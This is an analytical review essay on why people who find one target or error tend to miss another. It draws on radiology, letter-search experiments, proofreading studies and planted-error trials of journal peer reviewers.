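A loss that remains after all these corrections may still be a mere presence effect, in which B makes A easier to miss just by being there, for instance by cluttering the display or drawing the eye away from A. Adamo and colleagues note in their review that researchers had not explicitly discussed this possibility in this literature.

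The formula doesn't separate this from the effect of finding B when P(A) comes from single-target displays. If the presence of B makes A harder to find, the observed rate falls and the expected rate hardly moves, so the harm looks like the result of finding B. In the version that Adamo and colleagues give, all three terms come from dual-target displays. B is present in every one of those, so a loss due to its presence lowers the expected rate along with the observed one and largely drops out of the comparison. (Their review attributes the d of 0.95 to this version, but Becker and colleagues took the hit rates from single-target displays.)

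This version can also remove the real effect. Suppose that searchers always find B first and then find A only 50% of the time instead of 65%. The hit rate for A in dual-target displays is then 50%, so the expected rate is also 50%, and the result doesn't show the real loss of 15 points. The formula requires some displays in which searchers missed B or found A first, because only these show how well they find A when B is present but not yet found. Such displays are rare in experiments with one very easy target and one hard one, although the usual calculation is least biased in those experiments.

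*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bias by counting finds in any order. People looked for half-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, and each person saw only one of them. In a pilot experiment, 36 people found fewer hard faces when an easy one was also present, with a d of 0.46. The main experiments also found a reliable drop, both in 60 untrained people and in a smaller group of radiologists.

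These results show that the effect doesn't depend on the biased calculation or on the use of letters. They can't show whether the harm comes from finding the easy face or just from its being there. The researchers expected people to find nearly all the easy faces, and when searchers almost always find the first target, no scoring method can separate the effect of finding it from the effect of its presence.

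### Chance misses and hard targets

The expected rate is calculated on the assumption that, without a subsequent search miss effect, a searcher who finds B in a display is no more or less likely to find A in it. That would be false if some displays were hard as a whole, for instance because an unlucky arrangement of letters hid both targets. Searchers would then tend to find both targets or neither, which, as with the careful and careless reviewers, would make a real loss look smaller than it is.

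Showing people the same display twice helps to test whether they miss targets by chance or consistently miss particular ones. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe did this with displays that contained at most one target, a T. If a searcher misses 10% of targets on each viewing purely by chance, she should miss the same target twice in only 1% of displays (0.10 × 0.10). If she always misses certain targets, she should miss the same 10% both times. With clear white letters on a plain grey background, the misses were almost entirely due to chance. With letters of various greys on a noisy background, the misses were a mixture of both kinds, and searchers were more likely to miss the faint Ts repeatedly.

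*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, presented in May 2026, extended this method to displays with two Ts. When one T was faint and the other dark, searchers missed the same T on both viewings in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. They missed one T the first time and the other the second time in 4.9% of displays, close to the 4% expected by chance. If whole displays had been hard, these switches should also have been more common than chance, so the repeated misses seem to come from particular targets that are hard to see.

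This somewhat supports the assumption of independence. If A is poorly visible, P(A) is lower, which the formula already takes into account, and there is no reason to expect B to be harder to find. It also helps explain why matched displays removed some of the bias but not most of it, since matching can control for what makes a particular faint T hard to find but not for chance.

Lapses of attention remain a problem because comparing two viewings would not reveal that two misses had a common cause. A searcher who is distracted during one viewing may miss both targets, then find both on the next. If such lapses are frequent, finding the first target in the experiment with dark and faint Ts actually lowers detection of the other by somewhat more than 11 points.

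## Why does finding one target make people miss another?

Researchers have proposed four explanations. The satisfaction account is that searchers stop too early. The perceptual set account is that they keep looking, but mainly for more of what they have just found. The resource depletion account is that the first find takes up attention or memory needed for the rest of the search. The attentional template theory, from 2021, is an attempt to combine all three. Each explanation has some supporting evidence, but many of the experiments used the usual measure, which exaggerates the effect.

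### Stopping too soon

If searchers stop once they are satisfied, they should spend less time on images with two abnormalities than on images with one, because they will usually make their first find sooner. Berbaum and colleagues tested this with chest films in 1991. According to Adamo and colleagues, the radiologists spent about the same total time on both kinds of film, so they evidently kept looking after the first find. Fleck and colleagues later found the same with letters on a screen.

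Samuel and colleagues (1995) found the opposite: radiologists spent less time on films with several abnormalities. But they had only 30 seconds per film and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so the difference depends on the few searches that ended early. Adamo and colleagues doubt that the difference would have persisted if the radiologists had had longer.

Total time is a blunt measure in any case. Reporting an extra abnormality may itself take a few seconds, and then equal totals would conceal a slightly shorter search. An eye-tracking experiment of 2013 instead examined what people did just after finding a target. Adamo describes the result in his thesis: participants rarely quit without looking at anything else. In another of the experiments he describes, participants went on searching for an average of 6.6 seconds after clicking on the first target. When they found the second,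 they clicked on it 3.8 seconds after the first, so most of them gave themselves enough time. (They also had good reason to continue, since 80% of the displays held two targets.)

These are averages, and some people may stop too early even if most don't. Adamo and his colleagues therefore compared how long different participants kept looking after finding one target, using only displays in which they quit without finding another. People who quit sooner showed a larger subsequent search miss effect, even after the researchers controlled for vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention over a long period, which they measured with a separate task.

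This is probably the best evidence for the satisfaction account, but it is a correlation, so it doesn't show that finding a target made anybody hasty. Some people may be hasty searchers in general. Measuring the effect against each person's own hit rate for single targets doesn't correct for this if every display holds at least one target, as in the experiments in Adamo's thesis. Even a hasty person then has no reason to quit before finding something, so their haste would show only after the first find and would look like satisfaction.

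### What searchers expect

Stothart and Brockmole (2019) suggested that some people keep searching longer than others because they expect to find something more. According to Adamo and colleagues, the researchers sometimes paused the experiment after a first find to ask participants whether they expected a second target. Those who tended to expect one searched longer and were less likely to miss it.

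In this version of the satisfaction account, the searcher stops because she judges that another target is unlikely, not because she feels satisfied. If she is right, stopping is sensible. Researchers can test the account by changing what people expect and seeing whether this changes how they search after finding the first target.

*Great expectations* comes close to such a test. Two groups, totaling 84 students, searched the same displays of dark and faint Ts. Each display contained one or two targets. The procedure differed only in what the researchers told each group about the number of targets. They correctly told one group that there would be one or two, and told the other that there would be "up to 2 targets", meaning none, one or two.

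| | Told "0, 1, or 2" | Told "1 or 2" |
|---|---|---|
| **Found a faint T that was alone** | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| **Found a faint T that appeared with a dark one** | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| **Length of search after missing a lone faint T** | 9.4 s | 13.7 s |
| **Length of search after finding a lone faint T** | 9.6 s | 9.0 s |

Students who thought a display might be empty gave up more than four seconds earlier and missed many more of the lone faint Ts. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and the difference lasted through all nine blocks of the experiment. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy because people who expect few targets search less and find fewer, which confirms their expectation.

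Yet the instruction did not measurably affect the search for a second target. The two groups found equally many faint Ts in displays with two targets, and after finding a lone target they ended the search at about the same time. This result gives the satisfaction account little support, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because both groups knew that there could be two targets and the instruction changed only whether they expected a first one. The researchers also tested the groups one after the other instead of assigning students to them at random.

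The table also helps explain why the two groups differed in subsequent search misses. The hit rate for faint Ts was 5 points lower in displays with two targets among students told "0, 1, or 2", and 18 points lower among those told "1 or 2". The second group knew there was something to find, so they searched for nearly the full 15 seconds allowed. Once they had found one target, they no longer had that reason to keep searching.

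Some of the loss that psychologists measure may therefore come from people searching harder before the first find, rather than from any impairment after it. This concern applies to every experiment in which all displays contain a target, including the studies of the attentional blink and of clutter described below. Radiologists and reviewers do not know in advance whether there is anything to find, so they may be no more persistent before a first find than after it.

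### Looking for more of the same

The perceptual set account predicts that after finding one target, a searcher is more likely to notice similar targets and to miss different ones. For example, a radiologist who has just found a fracture would be more likely to notice another fracture and less likely to notice a tumour.

Early laboratory results did not fit the idea that people miss a second target because it differs from the first. Fleck and colleagues found the effect even when both Ts were faint. In the 2013 eye-tracking experiment, it made no difference whether the two Ts had the same rotation. Adamo replies that these experiments used too few kinds of target. Somebody who looks for dark and faint Ts several hundred times will soon have both constantly in mind, so finding one more would hardly change what they are looking for.

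The mobile game Airport Scanner avoids the problem because its players search for dozens of different objects. In the larger of the two studies that used it, the loss for the second object, by the usual measure, was 19.2 percentage points when the two objects were different and 6.5 points when they were identical. Colour made a small difference, with a loss of 14.7 points when the objects shared a colour and 17.4 when they didn't. Category made a larger difference. Among objects of the same colour, the loss was 12.6 points when both belonged to the same category, such as guns, and 18.8 when they didn't.

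Players were also better at spotting bullets after finding a gun than after finding some other object of the same colour. Bullets don't look much like guns, so the bias seems to extend to meaning as well as appearance, and "perceptual set" is too narrow a name for it. Similarly, a reviewer who has found a wrong date in a document may start to look for other factual slips, including wrong names and places, and pay less attention to the argument.

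This account doesn't easily explain why people miss a second object identical to the first. If finding a pistol prepares a player to see pistols, she should find a second pistol more easily than she would have found it alone. Adamo and colleagues conclude that a set can't be the whole explanation, and that some other effect of the first find must hinder the search more than the set helps it.

But the loss may not be real. Suppose that players find 90% of pistols, and that finding one doesn't affect whether they find the next. In bags with two pistols, they would find both 81% of the time and at least one 99% of the time, so they would find a second in 82% of the bags where they find a first. The usual measure would show a loss of 8 points, more than the 6.5 in the study. Without a corrected analysis, nobody can say whether players who have found one pistol are worse at finding another, or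 even slightly better.

The account has hardly been tested fairly in radiology, because researchers have varied how serious the injuries were but have not systematically varied how much they looked alike. The game provides good evidence that similarity affects which second targets people miss, but much less evidence about why finding a first target would make people miss more of them.

### Attention and memory taken up by the first find

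According to the resource depletion account, people miss further targets because finding the first leaves them too little memory or attention for the rest of the search. A searcher may need to remember what the first target was and where it was, to avoid reporting it twice. That would take up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at one time.

Cain and Mitroff (2013) tested the idea by removing the first target from the screen as soon as participants clicked on it. Participants then missed fewer second targets than when the first one stayed in view. The researchers reasoned that people don't need to remember the position of a target that is no longer there. In a later experiment, the search stopped when participants found the first target and resumed some displays later with that target removed. Participants then detected the remaining target as well as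 they detected single targets.

Removing a found target may help for reasons other than freeing working memory, since a target that stays on the screen can also attract the eye. According to Adamo, participants who looked back at found targets more often tended to make more subsequent search misses. *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues, 2019) describes a related result in which people also did better when the found target stayed but changed into something conspicuous and easy to distinguish. This could mean that they no longer had to remember where it was, or that they no longer mistook it for something worth checking. Removing the target can't distinguish between these explanations, and it also removes any effect of the target simply being there.

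Gorbunova and colleagues tried a more direct test. If a found target causes misses by filling working memory, filling it with something else should make those misses more frequent. Students memorised a few coloured squares or outlined shapes, searched a display for rectangles with a gap on a particular side, and then said whether a new set matched the first. They also did the search without the memory task. The table shows the share of low-salience targets they found.

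| What students memorised | Number of students | Lone target, without and with memory task | Target after a first find, without and with memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours | 30 | 65.3% → 61.4% | 49.6% → 49.2% |
| Four shapes | 24 | 74.0% → 67.8% | 65.0% → 56.5% |
| Three shapes | 24 | 73.8% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 67.7% |

The memory task did not harm the search for a second target significantly more than the search for a lone one in any of the three experiments. Four shapes were enough to make the students worse at searching in general, but by about the same amount in both cases. Gorbunova and colleagues conclude that depleted working memory does not cause subsequent search misses.

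The search did interfere with memory. In both experiments with shapes, students remembered the shapes less well when the display had contained two targets instead of one low-salience target (61.0% correct against 67.3%, and 75.2% against 79.4%). Searching for two targets and remembering shapes apparently draw on something in common. The students may have prioritized the search over the memory task, in which case the search results would understate how much the two compete.

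There are other reasons to treat the null result as tentative. The experiments were small, and the researchers counted only searches after which the student answered the memory question correctly, which may have excluded the ones that overloaded memory most. The students also memorised colours and shapes but not positions, and searchers may need to remember the position of a target they have found. Still, if a full working memory causes the effect, we would expect a different result.

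### The attentional blink and clutter

The evidence about attention is somewhat stronger. Much of it involves the attentional blink, a lapse that psychologists usually study by showing letters and digits one at a time in the same place, about ten per second. People who correctly report one target letter often miss another that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds later, perhaps because they are still processing the first.

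*Self-Induced Attentional Blink* looked for the same lapse in people searching a still display at their own pace. An eye tracker recorded where 28 participants looked as they searched for dark and faint Ts. The researchers selected displays in which a participant had looked at both Ts and found the dark one first. They then measured the time between the last look at the dark T and the look at the faint one.

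Participants were less likely to recognise the faint T if they looked at it 135 to 405 milliseconds after looking away from the dark one than if they reached it about a second after. They did better if they reached it within the first 135 milliseconds, as also happens in the standard blink task. Shorter looks at the faint T don't explain the dip, and neither does distance, since participants did best with faint Ts close to the dark one and steadily worse with those further away.

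Adamo's wording, that a blink-like effect at least partially accounts for subsequent search misses, fits the experiment better than the published abstract's claim that it "accounted for" them. Participants spent about 210 milliseconds on each distractor and another 60 moving to the next, so the effect reaches only one or two items after each look at the found target. It can't explain why people miss a target that they reach several seconds later, or one that they never look at.

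In a further study, Adamo compared people's performance in the standard blink task and the search task. People whose blink lasted longer missed more second targets, as did people with poor vigilance. The depth of the blink, meaning how far accuracy dropped, did not predict these misses. This is a little surprising, because Adamo uses depth to measure limited attentional capacity, which the first find is supposed to exhaust. The study fits better with the idea that some people take longer than others to recover from a find.

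Adamo counted how many other items lay close to the faint T in displays that 90 people had searched. People who had already found the dark T found the faint one 72.4% of the time when it had no near neighbours and 67.5% of the time when it had two. When the faint T was the only target, its neighbours made no difference, with hit rates of 93.9% and 94.3%. Adamo suggests that seeing a letter takes more attention when other items are close to it, and that searchers have less attention to spare after finding a target.

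However, a hit rate of 94% leaves little room for anything to improve or harm performance, and only a tenth of the displays contained a lone faint T. Adamo acknowledges both limits. With harder single targets, clutter might well have lowered both hit rates, and then the effect would not have been specific to second targets. Adamo and colleagues report a similar finding for displays with moving letters, where motion increased the effect.

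All these results are compatible with the claim that finding a target uses up some resource, but they are weaker evidence about what that resource is or how long it stays depleted. Adamo and colleagues concede that the resource depletion account has no specific mechanism to explain why finding a target should consume resources at all.

### The found target as a template

Adamo and colleagues try to explain these misses with the attentional template theory. A template is a mental representation of what a person is looking for, and it draws attention to things that resemble it. Before the search begins, the template for "any T" may be in long-term memory, where it takes little effort to maintain. Adamo and colleagues propose that when the searcher finds a particular T, that T automatically enters working memory and becomes the new template. An earlier version of the theory, in Adamo's thesis,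 was called the Flux Capacitor theory.

The theory has three tenets.

1. The found target becomes the template, so people miss fewer second targets that resemble it. Misses should become steadily less frequent as the resemblance increases.
2. Maintaining the template takes up working memory and attention. The more of these a searcher devotes to it, the more second targets she should miss.
3. The template loses its priority over time. Searchers should then become better at finding further targets, and the advantage of similar targets over dissimilar ones should disappear.

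Together, the tenets explain most of the earlier evidence. The template itself causes the bias towards similar objects, and the effort of forming it causes the attentional blink. On this view, people who stop soon after finding a target do badly because they give up before the template has faded. The satisfaction account explains the same correlation by the places they left unsearched.

Adamo and Schmidt have since reported three behavioural experiments and one that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Participants looked for up to two targets, each a T or an L, which could differ in shape and rotation. They missed the second target more often when it was unlike the first, and this difference appeared in searches lasting a second or less. The timing fits the third tenet, because a bias from a fading template should be strongest early on.

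The researchers recorded the P300, a brain response that occurs when a person recognizes something they are looking for. It was larger when the two targets were similar than when they were dissimilar. When participants found only one target, the response was the same whether or not a second had been present. The researchers interpreted this to mean that people who miss a second target don't give it the attention needed to recognize it.

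This is encouraging for the theory but not decisive. The work appeared as a conference abstract without sample sizes or hit rates, and came from researchers who helped devise the theory. A perceptual set would also lead people to miss dissimilar targets, and one would expect a missing P300 from almost any failure to recognise a target. A more distinctive test would be whether people who hold a found target more strongly in working memory miss more of the remaining targets. Adamo and colleagues proposed measuring this with brain recordings. The theory's supporters also have to explain why Gorbunova and colleagues saw no special harm to the search for a second target when they filled working memory with shapes.

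### Never seen, not recognised or dismissed

Eye tracking can narrow down the explanations because it shows whether searchers looked at the target they missed. Radiology researchers divide misses into three kinds.

- In a *sampling error*, the searcher never looks at the target.
- In a *recognition error*, she looks at it, but too briefly to recognise it.
- In a *decision error*, she looks at it for long enough to recognise it, then dismisses it. A radiologist may notice a cancer, for instance, and judge it to be a harmless lesion.

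Stopping too soon should produce sampling errors. If attention is still occupied by the first target, recognition errors should become more common. Adamo and colleagues note, however, that a searcher with less attention to spare may also take in less from the edges of her vision and so never look at the second target. A perceptual set could produce either kind of error. Nobody had tested this by 2021, because no study had varied how similar the targets were while recording eye movements.

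In the study by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, and recognition errors were 20% more common on films with several abnormalities than on films with one. In contrast, Adamo reports that students searching for letters in the 2013 experiment had never looked at 55% of the second targets they missed.

The share of missed targets that the students had looked at is less certain. Adamo's thesis puts it at about 20%, but a later review he wrote with colleagues puts it at about 50% for the same experiment. The thesis figures leave a quarter of the misses unaccounted for, so the review may have grouped the misses differently.

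The difference between radiologists and students probably comes more from what they were looking at than from the effect itself. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur and look there, but a faint lesion can look much like normal anatomy. The students' letters are scattered at random, and a T is easy to recognise once the eye is on it. People who check text may be more like radiologists, if they read every line but have trouble telling a false statement from a true one.

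These proportions alone don't show why the misses happen. Radiologists also look at lone abnormalities without reporting them, so a high share of such misses could just mean that chest films are hard to read. The increase on films with several abnormalities is more informative, but the 30-second limit makes even that hard to interpret.

Separating recognition errors from decision errors is harder still. Researchers usually choose a cut-off time and assume that anyone who looked at a target for longer recognised it. But some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so no single cut-off is right for all of them. In the study where radiologists described aloud what they were attending to, Berbaum and colleagues could check this assumption against the descriptions, and they then classed fewer misses as decision errors and more as recognition errors.

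None of this quite explains the reluctance to report in Berbaum and colleagues' 2015 study of digital images. Early stopping doesn't fit because the radiologists spent no less time on images with a nodule, and depleted attention doesn't fit because their detection did not measurably suffer.

Expectation is a better candidate. A radiologist who has found one abnormality may think another less likely, and so want stronger evidence before reporting it. *Great expectations* hints at this, since students told that a display might be empty also clicked on fewer distractors when it held one faint T (3.2% false alarms against 5.8%). But they also searched for less time, which would give them fewer chances to make such mistakes. It is still a conjecture that a first find raises a radiologist's standard of evidence.

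### Predictions for a long document

In a letter display, a searcher reaches the second target a few seconds after the first. The reviewer in the earlier example flags a wrong date on page 2 and reaches the reversed conclusion on page 19, perhaps half an hour later. The explanations make very different predictions for an interval that long.

| Explanation | Likely duration | Prediction for the reviewer |
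|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction, or low expectation** | Could last for the rest of the report | She skims, stops early or gives doubtful passages the benefit of the doubt |
| **Perceptual set** | Brief if automatic, long if she adopts it as a strategy | She catches more wrong dates and fewer faults in the reasoning |
| **Depleted attention** | About half a second | She may misread the next few words |
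| **Depleted working memory** | As long as she keeps the error in mind | She does worse until she has noted the error and moved on |
| **Attentional template** | Probably seconds | She favours similar errors close to the first one, and the bias then fades |

The attentional blink is much too short to cause a miss on page 19. In the half second it lasts, a person reads about two words, so at most it could hide a second mistake in the same sentence. The template theory also predicts little at that distance, since the similarity effect that Adamo and Schmidt reported appeared in searches of a second or less. Nobody has measured how long a template lasts in a reader, but one that survived seventeen pages of other material would go against the third tenet.

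It is less clear whether the working memory explanation applies here. By page 19 the wrong date is out of sight, as if an experimenter had removed it from the screen, and if the reviewer has written a comment about it, she no longer needs to remember it. But if later arguments depend on the date, she may spend several pages wondering which of them it undermines, and read those pages less carefully.

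The mechanisms that could last for half an hour depend on what the reviewer believes and decides to do. After finding a wrong date, she might check every other date in the report against a calendar and have less time for the conclusions. That would be a deliberate kind of perceptual set, and it need not involve the brief priming that may bias a player towards a second pistol. She might also feel that she has now done her job.

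Expectation could also help people find a second error. In most letter experiments, finding one target gives little information about whether there is another. But errors in a document often have a common source, such as a careless author or an unreliable database, so a wrong date on page 2 is some evidence that more errors will follow. A reviewer who infers this should read page 19 more carefully than if she had found nothing, which would make her more likely to catch the reversed conclusion there.

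## Does the effect occur when people check manuscripts, text and code?

People looking for typos seem to show the effect, though the evidence is limited. Nobody appears to have tested for it with errors of fact or reasoning, or in spreadsheets or program code. In the closest studies, researchers sent journal reviewers manuscripts with several planted errors. But all reviewers of a given manuscript received the same errors, so the results can't show whether finding one error made reviewers miss another.

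### Typos in paragraphs and word lists

*Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading* (2019), a conference abstract, describes two experiments. Participants looked for typos in paragraphs in the first experiment and in lists of words in the second. Some typos were easy to notice, such as "carpeb" for "carpet", and others were hard, such as "mitsake" for "mistake". Participants who detected an easy typo were less likely to detect a hard one.

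They also finished sooner, looked at the hard typo for less time and went back to it less often. The researchers conclude that these readers searched less thoroughly after the first find, which supports the satisfaction account. If they are right, these readers miss the second typo because they look at it too briefly, not because they stop searching before they reach it.

The shorter looks may be a result of the misses rather than their cause. People tend to look longer at a word once they notice something wrong with it. If participants missed more of the hard typos after a first find, for whatever reason, their average look at those words would be shorter. Comparing only the typos that participants missed would help to show whether the short looks caused the misses.

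The abstract gives no hit rates or numbers of participants and draws one conclusion from both experiments, so it is unclear how strong the effect was in the paragraphs. Gloskey's undergraduate thesis, *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors* (2018), compared words in a straight line with words scattered over the screen. In both arrangements, participants who found the easy typo first were less likely to find the hard one. The arrangement made no difference to these misses.

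This is close to the comparison that Adamo and colleagues showed to be biased, and the bias could be especially large in text. Someone who reads from left to right will usually find typos in the order they appear, even if the harder one comes first. If the hard typo comes first in half of the lines, she will find the easy one first in only about half of the lines where she finds both. In the earlier example, that was enough to create a spurious loss of 17 percentage points.

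With text, unlike scattered letters, researchers can remove this bias simply by putting the easy typo before the hard one in every line that contains both. A reader who goes in order then cannot find the hard one first. How much of the reported loss is real depends partly on whether the proofreading experiments did something like this.

Even a well-measured effect for typos would not show what happens with more serious errors. Both kinds of typo are visible within a single word, and participants reach the second soon after the first. A reviewer who flags a wrong date on page 2 and misses a reversed conclusion on page 19 is doing a different task.

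### Spreadsheets and program code

Researchers have planted errors in spreadsheets too, but mainly to count how many errors people find. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, a review of research on human error, reports that people inspecting spreadsheets alone find 50% to 60% of planted errors. For software, the figure is 40% to 60% of all errors. These are averages over whole inspections, so they don't show whether finding one error makes an inspector worse at finding the next.

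Researchers could test for the effect directly by correcting the most obvious planted error in half of the inspectors' copies and comparing how many of the other errors each group found.

### Manuscripts with planted errors

Journals have run larger experiments on their own reviewers. In 1998, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 262 reviewers a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. According to the medical blog KevinMD (2013), 203 reviewers evaluated it, and these are probably the ones who replied. The study is usually cited as Baxt and colleagues (1998).

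In the same year, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Ten years later, the largest study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, agreed to review three altered papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper.

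| Study | Planted errors | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| **Baxt and colleagues, 1998** | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| **Godlee and colleagues, 1998** | 8 weaknesses | 2 |
| **Schroter and colleagues, first paper** | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58 of the major errors |
| **Schroter and colleagues, second paper** | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.71 of the major errors |
| **Schroter and colleagues, third paper** | 9 major, 5 minor | 3.0 of the major errors |

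Reviewers therefore missed at least two-thirds of the major errors in every study that separated these from minor ones. Subsequent search misses could account for only part of this. Reviewers of the first *BMJ* paper found 29% of the major errors. If the effect lowered detection by about 11 percentage points, as it did in the experiment with dark and faint Ts, they would have found about 40% without it. The effect would then explain 11 of every 71 misses.

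The division into major and minor errors is also debatable. The errors classed as minor in the 1998 manuscript included fabricated references and a failure to report harm to participants, which many readers would consider serious.

### Reviewers who reject find more

The *BMJ* reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that the researchers had not assigned people to treatments fairly by chance. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40% of those who didn't.

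This could be because careful reviewers both find more errors and reject more papers, or because finding more errors gave reviewers more reason to reject. A subsequent search miss effect should instead reduce the number of errors that rejecting reviewers report, because a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may stop looking for others or stop writing them down.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) raise this last possibility in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, an earlier report on the same trial, acknowledging that some reviewers may not have persisted once they had identified enough errors to condemn the paper. The higher counts among rejecting reviewers don't rule this out. A careful reviewer might notice five major errors, list three and recommend rejection, while a careless one notices one, lists it and recommends revision. The careful reviewer leaves out two errors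 but still lists three times as many as the careless one.

Some reviewers evidently found many errors and others hardly any. If all reviewers had the same chance of finding any given error, and finding one did not affect the chance of finding others, the standard deviation on the first paper would be at most about 1.4 errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports 1.9. This variation between reviewers could easily hide a real loss after the first find, as in the earlier example of careful and careless searchers.

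The results for reviewers who left the trial after the first paper point in the same direction. They had found 2.11 major errors on average, compared with 2.67 among those who stayed, and 58% of them had recommended rejection, compared with 70%. People who drop out are plausibly less conscientious, and less conscientious reviewers might both find fewer errors and recommend rejection less often. But reviewers who find fewer errors also have less reason to reject, so these figures fit both explanations. The departures may also have helped to raise the averages on the later papers.

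The training in this trial provides better evidence about cause because the researchers assigned it at random. One group attended a workshop before reviewing the second paper, another worked through a package at home, and the third had no training.

| Training | Major errors found, second paper | Recommended rejection, second paper |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.13 | 76% |
| **Workshop** | 2.96 | 84% |
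| **Self-taught package** | 3.14 | 92% |

Training led reviewers to find more errors and to recommend rejection more often. It may have made them better at detecting errors, which then led them to reject more papers, or it may have made them stricter directly. On the third paper, about six months later, reviewers who had used the package still recommended rejection more often than the untrained group (91% against 74%), but the difference in errors found was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the first paper and for multiple tests.

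Schroter and colleagues expected early stopping to affect all three groups equally. That seems doubtful, because the trained groups rejected more often and so had more chances to stop early. If reviewers do stop at a fatal flaw, the trial understates how much the training helped them notice. Reviewers who stop early might be expected to finish sooner, but the time taken did not generally differ between groups, which is weak evidence against this.

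A reviewer may also form an opinion of a paper before finding any errors in it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and were less likely to recommend publishing it. The finding must therefore have changed how they read the methods or which errors they chose to report.

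In contrast, Godlee and colleagues changed the verdict without measurably changing the number of weaknesses that reviewers reported. Reviewers who did not know who had written the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0) compared with those who knew. They mentioned 1.7 or 2.1 weaknesses on average, depending on whether they had to sign their reports, while those who knew mentioned 1.8 or 1.9. If deciding to reject made people stop listing weaknesses, the reviewers who rejected more often should have listed fewer. However, reviewers mentioned only about two of the eight weaknesses on average, so the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

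### Data that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments varied whether a first error was present. The most useful addition would be a second version of the manuscript with sound randomisation and the same other eight major errors. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to one version and count only those eight errors. If a fatal flaw makes reviewers stop looking, the group given the biased randomisation should find fewer of them. If reviewers who recommend rejection find more errors only because they are careful, the two groups should find equally many.

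That comparison still wouldn't distinguish reviewers who stop noticing errors from those who stop writing them down. To tell them apart, an editor could accept each reviewer's verdict as final and then ask for any errors they had noticed but left out. Reviewers could also mark errors on the manuscript as they read, since a finished review doesn't record the order in which the reviewer found them. The editor could then see which reviewers had found the biased randomisation before they reached the other errors.

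Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, assessed ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. The studies compared reviewers with and without training, or with different kinds of training, so they don't test whether finding one error makes reviewers more likely to miss others.

### How documents differ from images

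Without a direct test, the best approach is to compare document review with the tasks in which researchers have found the effect. Some differences should weaken the effect and others strengthen it, but few of these inferences are firm.

Someone who reads a report line by line looks at every sentence, whereas students searching letter displays often never looked at the second target they missed. Reading in order should therefore prevent misses that come from not searching part of the material, but not those that come from reading less carefully. The linear arrangement of Gloskey's word lists did not protect against the effect. A reviewer can also start skimming after page 2 or send the report back without finishing it. The effect is probably weaker for someone who reads closely to the end, but there is little reason to expect this for other readers.

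Reading in order also resembles monitoring a radar screen, where signals arrive one after another. *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) reviews several monitoring experiments in which people detected a larger share of signals when there were more to detect. In one, operators noticed 46% of radar targets when ten appeared per hour and 88% when forty did. In another, people checking dial settings caught about 81% of the wrong ones when fewer than 2% were wrong, and about 95% when more than 20% were.

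Ahr describes the psychologist James Deese's explanation that detecting a signal restores a person's vigilance, which makes the next signal easier to detect if it comes soon afterwards. This is the reverse of a subsequent search miss. Deese's other explanation is that people become more vigilant when past experience leads them to expect more signals. In either case, finding an error on page 2 would help a reader find later ones, at least for a while. But the experiments varied how common signals were over a whole session, so they are only weak evidence about the effect of a single find. The *BMJ* trial hints at the same effect, because some reviewers realised that someone had deliberately corrupted the papers and said they had looked harder as a result.

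Another difference is that readers can spot many of the errors in a document only by understanding its content, and these errors are much harder to find. Panko reports that proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of typos that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live". In spreadsheets, people detect 85% to 99% of slips in typing or pointing, 40% to 60% of faulty formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as a missing variable.

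If finding one error makes people read less carefully, it should reduce detection more for errors that require understanding than for superficial ones. A skimming reader may still notice a misspelled heading but is unlikely to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow. This is plausible but untested. The loss is also limited for errors that few people would find anyway. If only 3% of reviewers would otherwise find a false premise, finding a typo first can lower that by at most three percentage points. The largest losses should therefore occur with errors of middling difficulty.

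Errors that require understanding are also harder to prove. Panko calls errors that are difficult to demonstrate even after someone has detected them "Cassandra errors". A reviewer who suspects a flaw in an argument might mention it if she had nothing else to report, but leave it out once she has found a date that is indisputably wrong. In a somewhat similar way, a nodule made radiologists reading digital chest images more reluctant to report other abnormalities. This suggests that reviewers may behave the same way, but nobody has tested it with documents.

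Some errors become visible only when a reader compares two passages, perhaps many pages apart, so she has to remember the first until she reaches the second. Distance seems to matter in spreadsheets, at least when people build them. Panko mentions an unpublished pilot study in which people made substantially more errors when a formula referred to cells that were off the screen. If a reviewer is still thinking about the first error she found, she may have less memory to spare for such comparisons, which would make her more likely to miss further errors.

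This inference is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the memory tasks of Gorbunova and colleagues did not specifically impair the search for a second target, although their participants did not have to compare items that were far apart. Second, suppose that a claim on page 1 contradicts another on page 19, and the reviewer finds a wrong date on page 2. She had already read page 1, so finding the date can't have affected how well she took in the first claim. It could only affect how well she remembers that claim, or how carefully she reads the one on page 19.

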